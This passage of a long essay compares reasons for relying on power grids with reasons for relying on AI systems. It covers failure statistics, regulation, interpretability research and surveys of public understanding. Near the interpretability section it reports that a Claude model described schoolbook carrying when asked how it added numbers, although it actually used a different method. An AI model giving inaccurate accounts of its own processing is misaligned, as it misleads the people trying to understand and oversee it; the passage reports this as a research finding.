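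Even a household that learned all this might be unable to act on it. A tenant in a small flat may be unable to afford a large battery and have nowhere to put a generator. She may have good reasons to expect the power to stay on, but she would have to rely on it almost as much without them.

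## How testing, standards and inspection support reliance

A tenant who can't examine the grid or afford a battery may still have good reasons to rely on it, because other people test it, inspect it and study its failures. Six things can support reliance on a system: its failure record, tests against a known design, independent inspection, investigation of past failures, the operator's liability, and fallbacks for when something breaks. Each does so only under certain conditions. For a failure record, a person can calculate how much evidence they need with simple mathematics.

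### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a house has had no power cut for ten years. Let *p* be the chance of a cut on any one day. If the days are independent, the chance of *n* days in a row without a cut is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the less likely such a long clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would give the record less than a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of

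*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the limit is about 3/*n*. Ten years (3,650 days) without a power cut are therefore compatible with an average rate as high as about 0.0008 cuts per day, or one every three years and four months. The best estimate of the rate is lower than this limit.

The same rule works for hours of operation.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With one system | With 10,000 identical systems |
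|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the strictest of these targets, a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for equipment on civil airliners. They think this is reasonable because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each airliner has many such systems.

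In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait for the first failure to 114 years.

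Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing each error they found and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of a wrong answer fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd error would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining errors would appear more and more rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

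Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the observer should put the chance that it will run for another *t* hours at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 but only a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of lasting another billion.

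All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini mention that American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until January 1990. But AT&T had changed its software the month before, so much of that record was for an older program.

Future conditions must also resemble past ones. Ten years of reliable power through mild winters is weak evidence that the grid will withstand a severe freeze. The trials must be independent too. If 10,000 neighbouring houses have power for a year, that doesn't provide 10,000 years of evidence about the grid, because a single failure could black out all of them. Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. For hours after its firewall upgrade, Optus seemed to have a clean record because nobody was counting failed emergency calls.

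Faster computers have made some of this easier. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and noted that engineers can now run very large numbers of simulated tests. The doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They still thought their main conclusion was right but rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to every system.

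### Testing against a known design

A new transformer has no operating record, so engineers use what they know about its design. To imitate lightning, a factory may test a transformer for a 400-kilovolt line with brief pulses of more than 1,000 kilovolts. Insulation that survives these pulses will normally survive weaker ones, so a few tests cover many conditions. Similarly, a protection engineer can test a relay just above and just below the current at which it should disconnect a line, because she knows nothing special happens at the values in between.

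If equipment responds smoothly to some known kind of stress, such tests are evidence that it will work in conditions nobody has tried. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually doesn't respond this way. It fails on particular combinations of events, such as the closely spaced messages that disabled AT&T's switches, and there may be no stress that testers could increase, as they would increase a voltage, to reveal those combinations.

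Engineers can still make a design easier to test. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping it simple, changing as little as possible from one version to the next, and separating the parts that matter for safety from the rest. They caution that even small changes can introduce new faults, and that a fix to some large programs is eventually as likely to make the program worse as better.

The equipment must also match the models that engineers test. Grid planners simulate the grid using models of power stations and customers, and an inaccurate model can let a dangerous grid pass the test. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), which represents publicly owned utilities, data centres twice cut their own demand by more than 1,000 megawatts in 2025. A sudden loss of demand raises the grid's frequency, so planners need to know when data centres will disconnect. NERC has called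 for more accurate models of them and is still working out how to check models of solar, wind and battery equipment.

### Mandatory standards and independent inspection

Before the 2003 blackout, NERC's reliability standards were voluntary, and it could not fine a company that ignored them. The task force that investigated the blackout made 46 recommendations, and *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008) notes that the first was to make reliability standards mandatory and legally enforceable. Congress did so in a 2005 law that allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the first mandatory standards took effect in 2007. NERC writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve them before they apply in the United States.

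Regional organisations do most of the checking. One of them, ReliabilityFirst, covers an area that includes Ohio, where the 2003 blackout began. Its *Impact Report 2025* (2025) describes how it monitors and enforces the standards and helps utilities find and reduce risks. Inspectors can't check everything, so they concentrate on what they consider the largest risks. *Main Articles* (2026), from Texas RE, the regional organisation for most of Texas, lists physical security as one of these risks for 2026.

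The standards also require staff who run the main grid from a control room to hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and renew every three years through further training. The certificate is good evidence that an operator knows the rules and the standard responses to common faults, but weaker evidence of how she would react if her alarms stopped without warning.

Inspection gives a householder reason to rely on the grid if the inspectors are competent, independent of the company, and able to see the equipment and force corrections. They also have to check the right things. If a rule only requires a company to have a plan for cutting trees, an inspector can approve the plan even when a tree is growing into a line. The current American standard for high-voltage lines instead requires companies to inspect the lines every year and to keep plants a minimum distance from the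 wires, which an inspector can measure.

Outside monitoring can also fail for ordinary reasons, as MISO's did in 2003 when its software was out of use, so it adds little safety unless someone checks that it is working.

### Investigating failures

After a failure, investigators can find mistakes that no test revealed, and their findings can help protect every other system with the same weakness. This works only if companies report failures and keep the evidence, and someone acts on the findings.

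The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had no general requirement to report outages when AT&T's network failed in 1990, and introduced one in 1992. Under rules that date from 2004, a phone company must generally report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and affects at least 900,000 "user-minutes", which is 30,000 customers for half an hour. The company must notify the FCC within two hours and submit a final report within 30 days. The reports let the FCC look for patterns across companies, but it normally keeps them confidential, partly because they could help an attacker, so customers can't use them to compare networks.

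Tests and models can't show that an airliner is as reliable as the rules require, a problem that Butler and Finelli identified. Yet airliners have become about that reliable. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that this is because manufacturers keep their designs stable and study crashes closely. Each new model resembles earlier ones that have flown for millions of hours, so engineers can learn from a long history of failures and remove their causes.

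Downer thinks some of those failures revealed mistakes that nobody could have been expected to avoid. His example in *Anatomy of a disaster* (2010) is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, which lost a large section of its roof in 1988. Engineers had expected a crack in the fuselage to open a small flap and let the air out gradually, but many tiny cracks joined up instead. He calls such events epistemic accidents because they happen when a reasonable belief about the technology turns out to be false. The example is open to dispute because the official investigation blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage.

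Tests still deserve some of the credit for the safety of airliners because they remove many faults before anyone boards, though nobody can rerun aviation history without them to see how much they contributed. But the Boeing 737 MAX fits Downer's account well. Boeing added new flight-control software to a proven old design, regulators approved it, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The new software had made part of the design's earlier safety record irrelevant. The case also shows a weakness in learning from crashes, because investigators were still working on the first crash when the second happened.

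Downer concludes that aviation's methods transfer poorly to other technologies. Engineers get far less experience, for instance, from a type of nuclear reactor with only a few dozen examples than from an airliner with thousands, and the public would not accept learning from a series of meltdowns. Power grids fall in between, because lines, relays and transformers exist in huge numbers and fail often enough for engineers to know them well. But there are only a few large grids, and they are changing quickly. North America gained more than 58 gigawatts of generating capacity in the year to summer 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card. But Read the Fine Print* (2026). By Downer's argument, a householder therefore has better reason to expect her local transformer to work than to think a regional blackout is almost impossible.

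Grid engineers can partly make up for this by studying events that caused no blackout. For example, NERC has published a review of the risks from cryptocurrency computers that disconnect when the voltage changes. Engineers also have to act on what they learn. After a freeze in 2011 disabled power stations in Texas, FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for winter but did not require it. In February 2021 power stations froze again, and about 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas lost power.

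### Liability

Liability means a company has to pay for harm it causes. A customer who knows her electricity supplier would lose a lot of money in a blackout has some reason to think it tries to prevent one. This is indirect evidence that the supply is reliable, because a company may try hard and still not know about a fault. The evidence counts only if courts or regulators can trace the harm to the company, the company can afford to pay, and the payment is large compared with what it would save by taking the risk.

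American law often protects utilities from claims over lost power. During New York's 1977 blackout, a 77-year-old tenant fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building. In 1985 the state's highest court ruled that he could not sue the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, because his contract covered only his flat and the landlord's covered the stairs. The court had already upheld a finding of gross negligence against the company in another case from the same blackout, but it feared that if everyone in the city could sue, the company's liability would have no limit.

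People harmed by a blackout may therefore have little power to make the company pay, and fines partly make up for this. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout, a small sum for a utility with billions of dollars in annual revenue.

Liability can also push a company toward the wrong decision if it covers only some kinds of harm. Pacific Gas and Electric sought bankruptcy protection in 2019, facing enormous claims for wildfires that its equipment had started in California. That autumn it cut power to hundreds of thousands of customers on windy days to avoid starting more. This may have been the right decision, but the company made it knowing that it would have to pay for fires and mostly not for outages.

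### Fallbacks

A fallback lowers the reliability a system needs. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surroundings of a critical program so that nobody has to depend on it completely. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines that required engineers to assume safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that needed better protection than that also had to have a separate safety system.

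If two systems each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million uses. Engineers can show this by testing each system a few thousand times instead of testing the pair several million times.

However, the failures are often not independent. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same job. One input in 100 is difficult, and each program fails on a tenth of the difficult inputs but never on the others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, but both fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separately written programs were more reliable together than alone, but the improvement was much smaller than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that checking for independence at very low failure rates would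 take as long as the tests it was meant to replace.

An identical spare is even less independent. AT&T's switches had spare processors that ran the same faulty program, and FirstEnergy's backup computer failed 13 minutes after the main one. A phone mast with its own battery is a better fallback in a power cut, because it can work without the grid until the battery runs out. Fallbacks also need regular testing, since a generator that has not run for years may not start.

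### Have the rules made blackouts rarer?

Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, found no decrease in the frequency of large American blackouts from 1984 to 2006, before the standards became mandatory, even though control rooms had acquired much better computers. They used blackout reports and concentrated on blackouts of at least 300 megawatts, because companies had not reported smaller ones consistently. After adjusting for growth in demand, they counted about 12 of these a year. They still found no decrease when they left out blackouts caused by hurricanes and other extreme natural events, but they also did not find enough evidence to say that the frequency had risen.

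These figures end just before the mandatory standards took effect, so they can't show whether the standards work. Based on these figures, if the standards cut the number of large blackouts by a fifth, and blackouts occurred independently, researchers would need about ten years of new data for an even chance of detecting the change.

The largest blackouts are even harder to study. Hines and colleagues found that, among blackouts of more than about 1,000 megawatts, those at least ten times as large were only about 16 times as rare. A few very large blackouts therefore account for much of the total loss, and several years without one are weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

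More recent figures are mixed. NERC (2025) reported that transmission outages were becoming shorter and less severe, and that companies were restoring service faster. Its 2026 report, which the American Public Power Association summarises, found that the main grid performed reliably in 2025. But conventional power stations were unexpectedly unavailable more often, with an outage rate of 9.2 percent compared with the usual 7 or 8 percent. Old coal plants and gas plants caused most of the increase. Customers did not lose power as a result, but operators had less spare capacity.

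The best recent evidence for the standards comes from winter storms, because NERC introduced mandatory cold-weather rules after the 2021 freeze. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) describes a joint review in which FERC and NERC credited better preparation and transfers of electricity between regions with avoiding planned blackouts. *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements During Winter 2026* (T&D World, 2026) adds that outages were similar in size to those in January 2025, so the sharp fall in Howland's title is relative to earlier storms.

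The review doesn't prove that the cold-weather rules caused the improvement. Storms differ, and the Secretary of Energy had issued emergency orders that made extra power stations available. The government had used this emergency authority more than 40 times since May 2025 to keep plants open, according to National Law Review. NERC also has an interest in the result, since it wrote the rules and helped to review their effect. Still, its chief executive, Jim Robb, said that the storms had brought the system "close to the edge", which an organisation trying only to praise its own work would be unlikely to say.

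The evidence moderately supports the claim that specific rules can prevent specific failures, such as power stations freezing. It gives much less support to the broader claim that mandatory standards have made very large blackouts rarer.

### Regulatory capture and box-ticking

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. NERC is an obvious candidate. Robb (2026) told Congress that it develops its standards with grid owners and operators, consumers, and government regulators. Industry representatives also vote on drafts. A company can therefore help write the rules that inspectors will later apply to it, and it has a reason to prefer rules it already meets.

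One reply is that the people who run the grid know most about how it can fail, so a regulator that excluded them would write worse rules. The law also lets FERC reject a standard or order NERC to address a problem, although FERC can't write the standard itself. When FERC reviewed the first 107 proposed standards in 2007, it approved 83 and ordered changes to 56 of those. This is good evidence that FERC did not just accept whatever the industry proposed. But it can overrule the industry only on problems it knows about, and much of its information comes from the companies.

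Regulatory capture may be more dangerous where inspectors depend on a company to understand its new design. American regulators had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Delegation saves money and uses the best-informed people, but it leaves passengers with less independent inspection than the certificate seems to imply.

Box-ticking is a separate problem that can occur even when the regulator is honest. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that software standards recommend good practices without much evidence that these make failures less likely, so a company can follow all of them without knowing how reliable its program is. They also warned that compliance-based schemes give companies little incentive to learn whether the practices work once an inspector has approved the paperwork.

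A defender of such standards could point out that many serious failures involve skipped basic steps. A checklist might have led FirstEnergy to trim the trees, though it would not have revealed the mistake in AT&T's software. Standards therefore protect better against known dangers than unknown ones.

Regulators can make box-ticking less likely by setting rules about results, such as the minimum distance between trees and power lines. This is harder for rare failures, because a company may go decades without one whether or not its practices are good. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that the industry collect evidence about the practices themselves, for example by recording how often a "proved" property of a program later turns out to be false. For this to work, companies would have to publish their mistakes, and many have commercial reasons not to.

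## How well users and developers understand AI systems

The developers of a chatbot such as ChatGPT know how they built it and how well it does on average, but they often can't explain a particular answer, because nobody chose most of the numbers inside it. An inspector can check a relay on the power grid, by contrast, because an engineer chose its settings and wrote down what they are for. Most users know much less than the developers, and many think the chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

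### What people think a chatbot does

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. The program adds one piece, runs again on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults about how AI works. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post by the education researcher Punya Mishra, analyses the published data. The poll found that 86 percent of respondents knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. The pollsters also asked what the AI is doing when it responds to a question.

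| Answer | Percentage who chose it |
|---|---|
| "Looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45 |
| "Guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" (correct) | 28 |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21 |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6 |

People did a little better when asked how AI systems learn to write. Thirty-nine percent correctly answered that the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33 percent thought programmers had written down rules for writing.

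Most people had a functional understanding of chatbots and few had a mechanistic one. Respondents did only slightly better than chance on the question in the table, but they were not guessing at random, since nearly half chose the same wrong answer, the database. Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the mistake. Among regular users, 27 percent chose the right answer and 44 percent chose the database.

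People who think chatbots look up their answers in a database have some reason to, because many chatbots can search the web before they reply and show links under their answers. The model still composes the reply itself, though, and can misreport the page it found.

A user's idea of how a chatbot works matters when the chatbot cites a book. Someone who thinks it looks up answers in a database will assume the book exists, while someone who knows that it produces likely text has reason to check, because it can produce a plausible title and author for a book nobody wrote. Similarly, people who think programmers wrote a chatbot's rules may assume that a programmer could find the rule behind a bad answer.

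In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Seventy percent said that generative AI, the kind that produces text or pictures, makes mistakes at least sometimes, and a majority said it at least sometimes makes up things that don't exist. Only 51 percent knew that a "hallucination" is something the AI has made up, though this question was partly a test of vocabulary. Many people therefore seem to know that chatbots invent things without knowing the word for it or why it happens.

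About three-quarters of the people who answered a question about checking AI's results said they checked them at least some of the time, for example against other websites. They may have exaggerated, as people do about good habits. Trust was linked much more strongly to finding AI useful than to being familiar with it. After Kelley and colleagues adjusted for other attitudes, people who rated AI very or extremely useful had 21 times the odds of trusting its results compared with those who saw no use in it. People who were very familiar with it had 2.3 times the odds of those who were not familiar at all. The survey can't show whether people trust AI because it is useful to them or use it because they trust it.

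*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that 63 to 70 percent of people in Britain trust the accuracy of chatbot information at least somewhat, depending on the topic. On most topics, they trust experts, online searches, friends and family more. Many people have little experience by which to judge chatbots, since about half of American adults do not use them, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

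### Explanations that people read too much into

Researchers have tried to give people better mental models by having AI systems explain their decisions. Most of the early experiments used systems much simpler than today's chatbots.

In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI system's individual decisions produce an illusion of explanatory depth. For a loan application, such an explanation might show how much the applicant's income counted in her favour and her debts against her. People rated their own understanding of the system lower after the researchers tested it, much as people do when tested on how zips work. Xuan, Small and colleagues add in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) that the participants had drawn conclusions about how the whole system worked from explanations of single decisions.

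Xuan and colleagues tested 200 people with four kinds of accurate explanation. For each, participants judged one statement that the explanation supported and one that it left open. Suppose a bank accurately tells a man that its program would have approved his loan if he had earned £3,000 more. That explanation leaves open whether income affects the program's decisions more than anything else does.

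The explanations that people found easiest to understand, such as a chart of how much each factor counts, were also the ones they most often read too much into. People who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who noticed that the explanation did not settle the question. A clear and accurate explanation can therefore leave someone with a false belief, because it does not indicate which questions it leaves unanswered.

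*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which AI systems' explanations were misleading. The researchers asked the systems questions about pictures, but secretly removed the colour from half of the pictures. The 160 participants saw every picture in colour. Half of the participants saw only the system's answers, and the other half also saw its explanations. The researchers hoped the explanations would help people notice that the system could not see colours.

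In one study, people who saw explanations rated the systems as more competent, whether or not the systems had received the pictures in colour. An example from the study shows one reason. Asked what season a picture showed, a system without colour wrongly answered autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had learned from human explanations that people mention green trees. A participant who read this had no reason to suspect that the system saw only grey, so the result reflects a flaw in the explanations more than in the participants' judgement.

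Both results fit a warning in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) that more explanatory material may make people trust a system more without helping them understand it.

### Tests with language models

Language models can explain their answers fluently, and some write pages of reasoning before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such explanations and reasoning help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They used difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam and recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates who could follow the subject but would struggle to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

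| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Judgements correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 53 | 54 |
| The model's written reasoning | 76 | 55 | 60 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65 | 52 | 56 |
| An argument for the answer | 75 | 58 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 60 |

Half of the answers were right, so the percentages for wrong answers follow from the other two columns. Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only two-sided arguments help them judge. The figures support this less clearly than Palod and colleagues suggest. Written reasoning made people accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, and it led to as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments did. Each group judged only about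 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could explain the differences in how many of those answers they accepted.

The experiment shows more clearly that none of the explanations helped much. The best groups were right 60 percent of the time, when guessing would have made them right 50 percent of the time.

Another way to test understanding is to ask people what the model will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes an experiment in which 28 people saw how GPT-4 had answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car. They then predicted its answer to a variation, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a *sports* car. Their predictions were right 61.4 percent of the time without an explanation from the model and 63.4 percent with one, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. This looks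 very like the illusion of explanatory depth, although people always saw the explanation second, so they might have grown more confident with practice.

The explanations may contain more information than people get from them. Hong and Roth also had other AI models make the predictions, and the models' predictions improved by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points when they could read the explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that models' explanations of their own behaviour help other models predict it. The explanations written for users helped more than the raw reasoning, even though the raw reasoning was over five times as long.

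GPT-4 was released in 2023 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, so neither experiment shows how well people do with the best current models. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but it may write more convincing arguments for those that remain, and its users may have lost the habit of looking for them.

### What developers know

Developers know a great deal that users do not. They choose the model's architecture (the sequence of calculations it performs) and write the program that trains it. Training starts with billions of random numbers, called weights. The program gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual continuation, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that continuation more likely. It repeats this for trillions of pieces of text. Developers then train the model further, using examples of the kind of answers they want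 and scores that favor such answers.

They can also predict how well a larger model will do on average. The usual measure is the loss, the average of

−ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 25 percent would have a loss of about 1.39, and a perfect one would have a loss of zero. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that the loss fell by about 11 percent each time they used ten times as much computing, provided that the model and the training text grew to match. In 2023 the company said it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth as much computing.

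A model's loss, which is its average prediction error, is little help in predicting particular abilities. In one test that OpenAI used with GPT-4, models had to judge whether a bet had been a good decision, given the odds and the outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones because they were more influenced by whether the bet had won, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right. Someone who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a worse score, even with a perfect forecast of GPT-4's loss.

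Developers also usually can't work out why a model gave a particular answer. They can record every calculation, but a model with 70 billion weights does about 140 billion of them for each word or part of a word it writes, and the record doesn't show what any of them is for.

To find out what a model will do in a new situation, developers generally have to put it in that situation, or one like it, and watch. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text has 10^50 possible inputs that are just ten pieces long. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Power grid engineers can't study every combination of failures either, but they can use the physics of the grid to decide which ones to study. Developers have no comparable theory for predicting which questions will produce a bad answer.

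### How researchers look inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe two interpretability methods that they built into a website for people with no training in AI.

Both methods depend on how the model processes text. It first splits the text into tokens, which may be words or parts of words. One model in the Llama family needs four tokens for "Colosseum". It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, typically several dozen. Each layer revises every list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a given token *t* is

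exp(*s*ₜ) / Σ exp(*s*)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If "Rome" scored 5, "Paris" scored 2 and there were no other tokens, "Rome" would have a probability of about 95 percent.

The first method, the logit lens, applies this last conversion early. Researchers take the list after, say, layer 20 and see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. The top tokens in early layers often have little to do with the answer, but the answer moves to the top in later layers.

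The logit lens shows what information a list contains, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test that with activation patching, which takes three runs of the model.

1. They run it on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, which it completes with "Paris", and save the lists.
2. They run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome".
3. They run the Colosseum sentence again, but at one layer they replace one list with the saved list from the Eiffel Tower sentence.

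If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied list was enough to change it. If the answer stays the same, the information that mattered was elsewhere.

In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, copying the list from layer 20 at the word "Tower" changed the answer to "Paris". But when they read the same list with the logit lens, the top token was "France", and "Paris" came third. Someone who had used only the lens might have concluded that the model had not yet identified the city.

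A successful patch explains one feature of one answer. It doesn't show how the model came to connect the tower with Paris, or what it would do with a less famous building. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment across layers, words and pairs of sentences. A ten-token sentence in a model with 80 layers has 800 places to patch, and patching them one at a time can still miss information that the model stores in several places.

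More elaborate methods explain more of a model's behavior, but not all of it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They also found that the model added two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact calculation of its last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only part of what the model did.

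People without technical training can use such methods but find it hard to generalise from the results. In an early workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for philosophy students, one student gave a model pairs such as "actor: actress" and asked it to complete "pilot". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student didn't know how to tell whether this reflected a general tendency.

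Lincroft and colleagues later compared their website with an older teaching tool that explains a model's architecture. The 61 participants had no formal background in AI. On 13 questions about how language models work, users of the new site averaged 7.4 correct answers and users of the older tool averaged 8.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups rated their ability to explain the material almost equally, at 3.45 and 3.30 out of 5. Nobody took the quiz beforehand, so the study didn't measure how much either group learned, but the results suggest that looking inside a model is not a quick way for a beginner to understand it.

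### Parts that nobody designed

AI developers understand the individual parts of their systems less well than engineers understand the parts of a power grid or telephone network. No grid engineer understands the whole grid, but someone designed each relay, tested it and documented its purpose. Similarly, when AT&T's engineers found the misplaced instruction that had brought down their network in 1990, they could say what it did and what would change if they removed it.

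When a model gives bad legal advice, its developers can't fix it by removing a faulty instruction. They can train it on better examples, but this changes many weights at once and may alter its answers on other subjects, so they have to test it again. No one decided that layer 20 should connect a tower with France, so researchers have to discover that connection, as a biologist discovers what an organ does.

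This contrast can be exaggerated. AT&T's engineers had read their program and still missed the mistake. Engineers can know every part of a grid without knowing how hundreds of solar farms will behave together, as Spain found in 2025. Developers have some advantages over grid operators. Operators have to estimate the flow on a line that has no meter, while developers can record every number in a model. Developers can also rerun the computation behind an answer a thousand times, changing one thing each time, which nobody can do with a blackout. But they can't tell what most of the numbers mean.

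### Drugs, brains and illusions in science

Another reasonable objection is that people depend on many things that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Airline passengers rely on pilots, although no neuroscientist could trace a pilot's decision to turn left through her brain cells.

These examples show that people can predict what something will do without knowing its mechanism, but not that developers can predict what a language model will do. Aspirin is the same molecule in every tablet, and doctors had decades of experience with its usual effects, whereas developers replace their models every few months and users give them tasks that nobody has tested. Pilots are easier to predict because they are people. An examiner who watches a pilot land safely in a strong crosswind can assume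 that she could also land in a light one, but a language model may solve a hard problem and then fail an easier version of it.

AI models may not stay opaque for as long as brains. Interpretability researchers can record every unit in a model and copy the model's state from one moment to another, while neuroscientists can do neither with a working brain.

In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, published in April 2026, Richard Shiffrin, Stephen Stigler and Frank Keil argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, partly because a model that predicts well seems to explain well. They mention ChatGPT as a program that often predicts well but that almost nobody can understand. They also describe how Isaac Newton, in the 1690s, correctly calculated which of three outcomes with dice was the most likely, but explained his answer in a way that would have given wrong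 answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

Daniel Heck, a psychologist, replied in September with *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026). He agrees that every scientific explanation is incomplete but objects to calling them all illusions. He would keep the word for cases such as when scientists ignore evidence against their explanation or don't realise how little it covers.

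Heck's narrower use of "illusion of explanatory depth" is better here because it excludes people who know where their explanations stop. By this standard, the Anthropic researchers who reported success with about a quarter of their prompts did not have the illusion. A developer would have it if he thought he understood a model because he had correctly forecast its loss.

To find out which explanations are illusions, Heck also suggests that researchers write down in advance what an explanation predicts, then test it in new conditions. They should also check that a change affects only what the explanation says it should. Activation patching already allows tests of this kind. If a researcher thinks the model gets a building's city from a particular list, then replacing that list should change the city in sentences she has not yet tried, but not the model's answer about the building's age. Newton's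 explanation of the dice would have failed such a test, although his answer was right.

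## Which grounds for reliance hold for advanced AI

If developers can't explain most of a model's answers, the people who rely on it need other reasons to expect it to work well. The obvious candidates are the six grounds for relying on a power grid: its failure record, tests, independent inspection, investigation of failures, liability and fallbacks. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether these are enough when nobody understands what happens inside the model.

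### The dispute over opaque AI

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without being certain how it works, because trials show that it helps. London was writing about medical programs whose answers researchers can check against patients' outcomes. His argument implies that a program that does well in a good trial will do about as well in hospitals. Trials are not enough if programs often pass them and then fail in hospitals.

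*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) objects to holding AI to a higher standard of explanation than people. It argues that people accept a judge's reasons for a sentence without asking how her brain produced them, so they should ask AI for the same kind of reasons and no more. One test is whether people can predict a model's later decisions from its stated reasons as well as they can predict a judge's from hers. Hong and Roth's participants predicted GPT-4's answers barely better with its explanations than without them, but the experiment had no human explanations for comparison.

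In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want to see inside a program for some further purpose, which they can often achieve in other ways. For example, an auditor can look for sex discrimination by comparing a program's decisions about equally qualified men and women. To test this view, researchers could give two groups of auditors the same flawed models, let only one group look inside them, and count the flaws each group finds.

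The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that companies can keep control of it with familiar measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a program may access. If they are right, serious AI accidents should mostly happen where companies neglect these measures.

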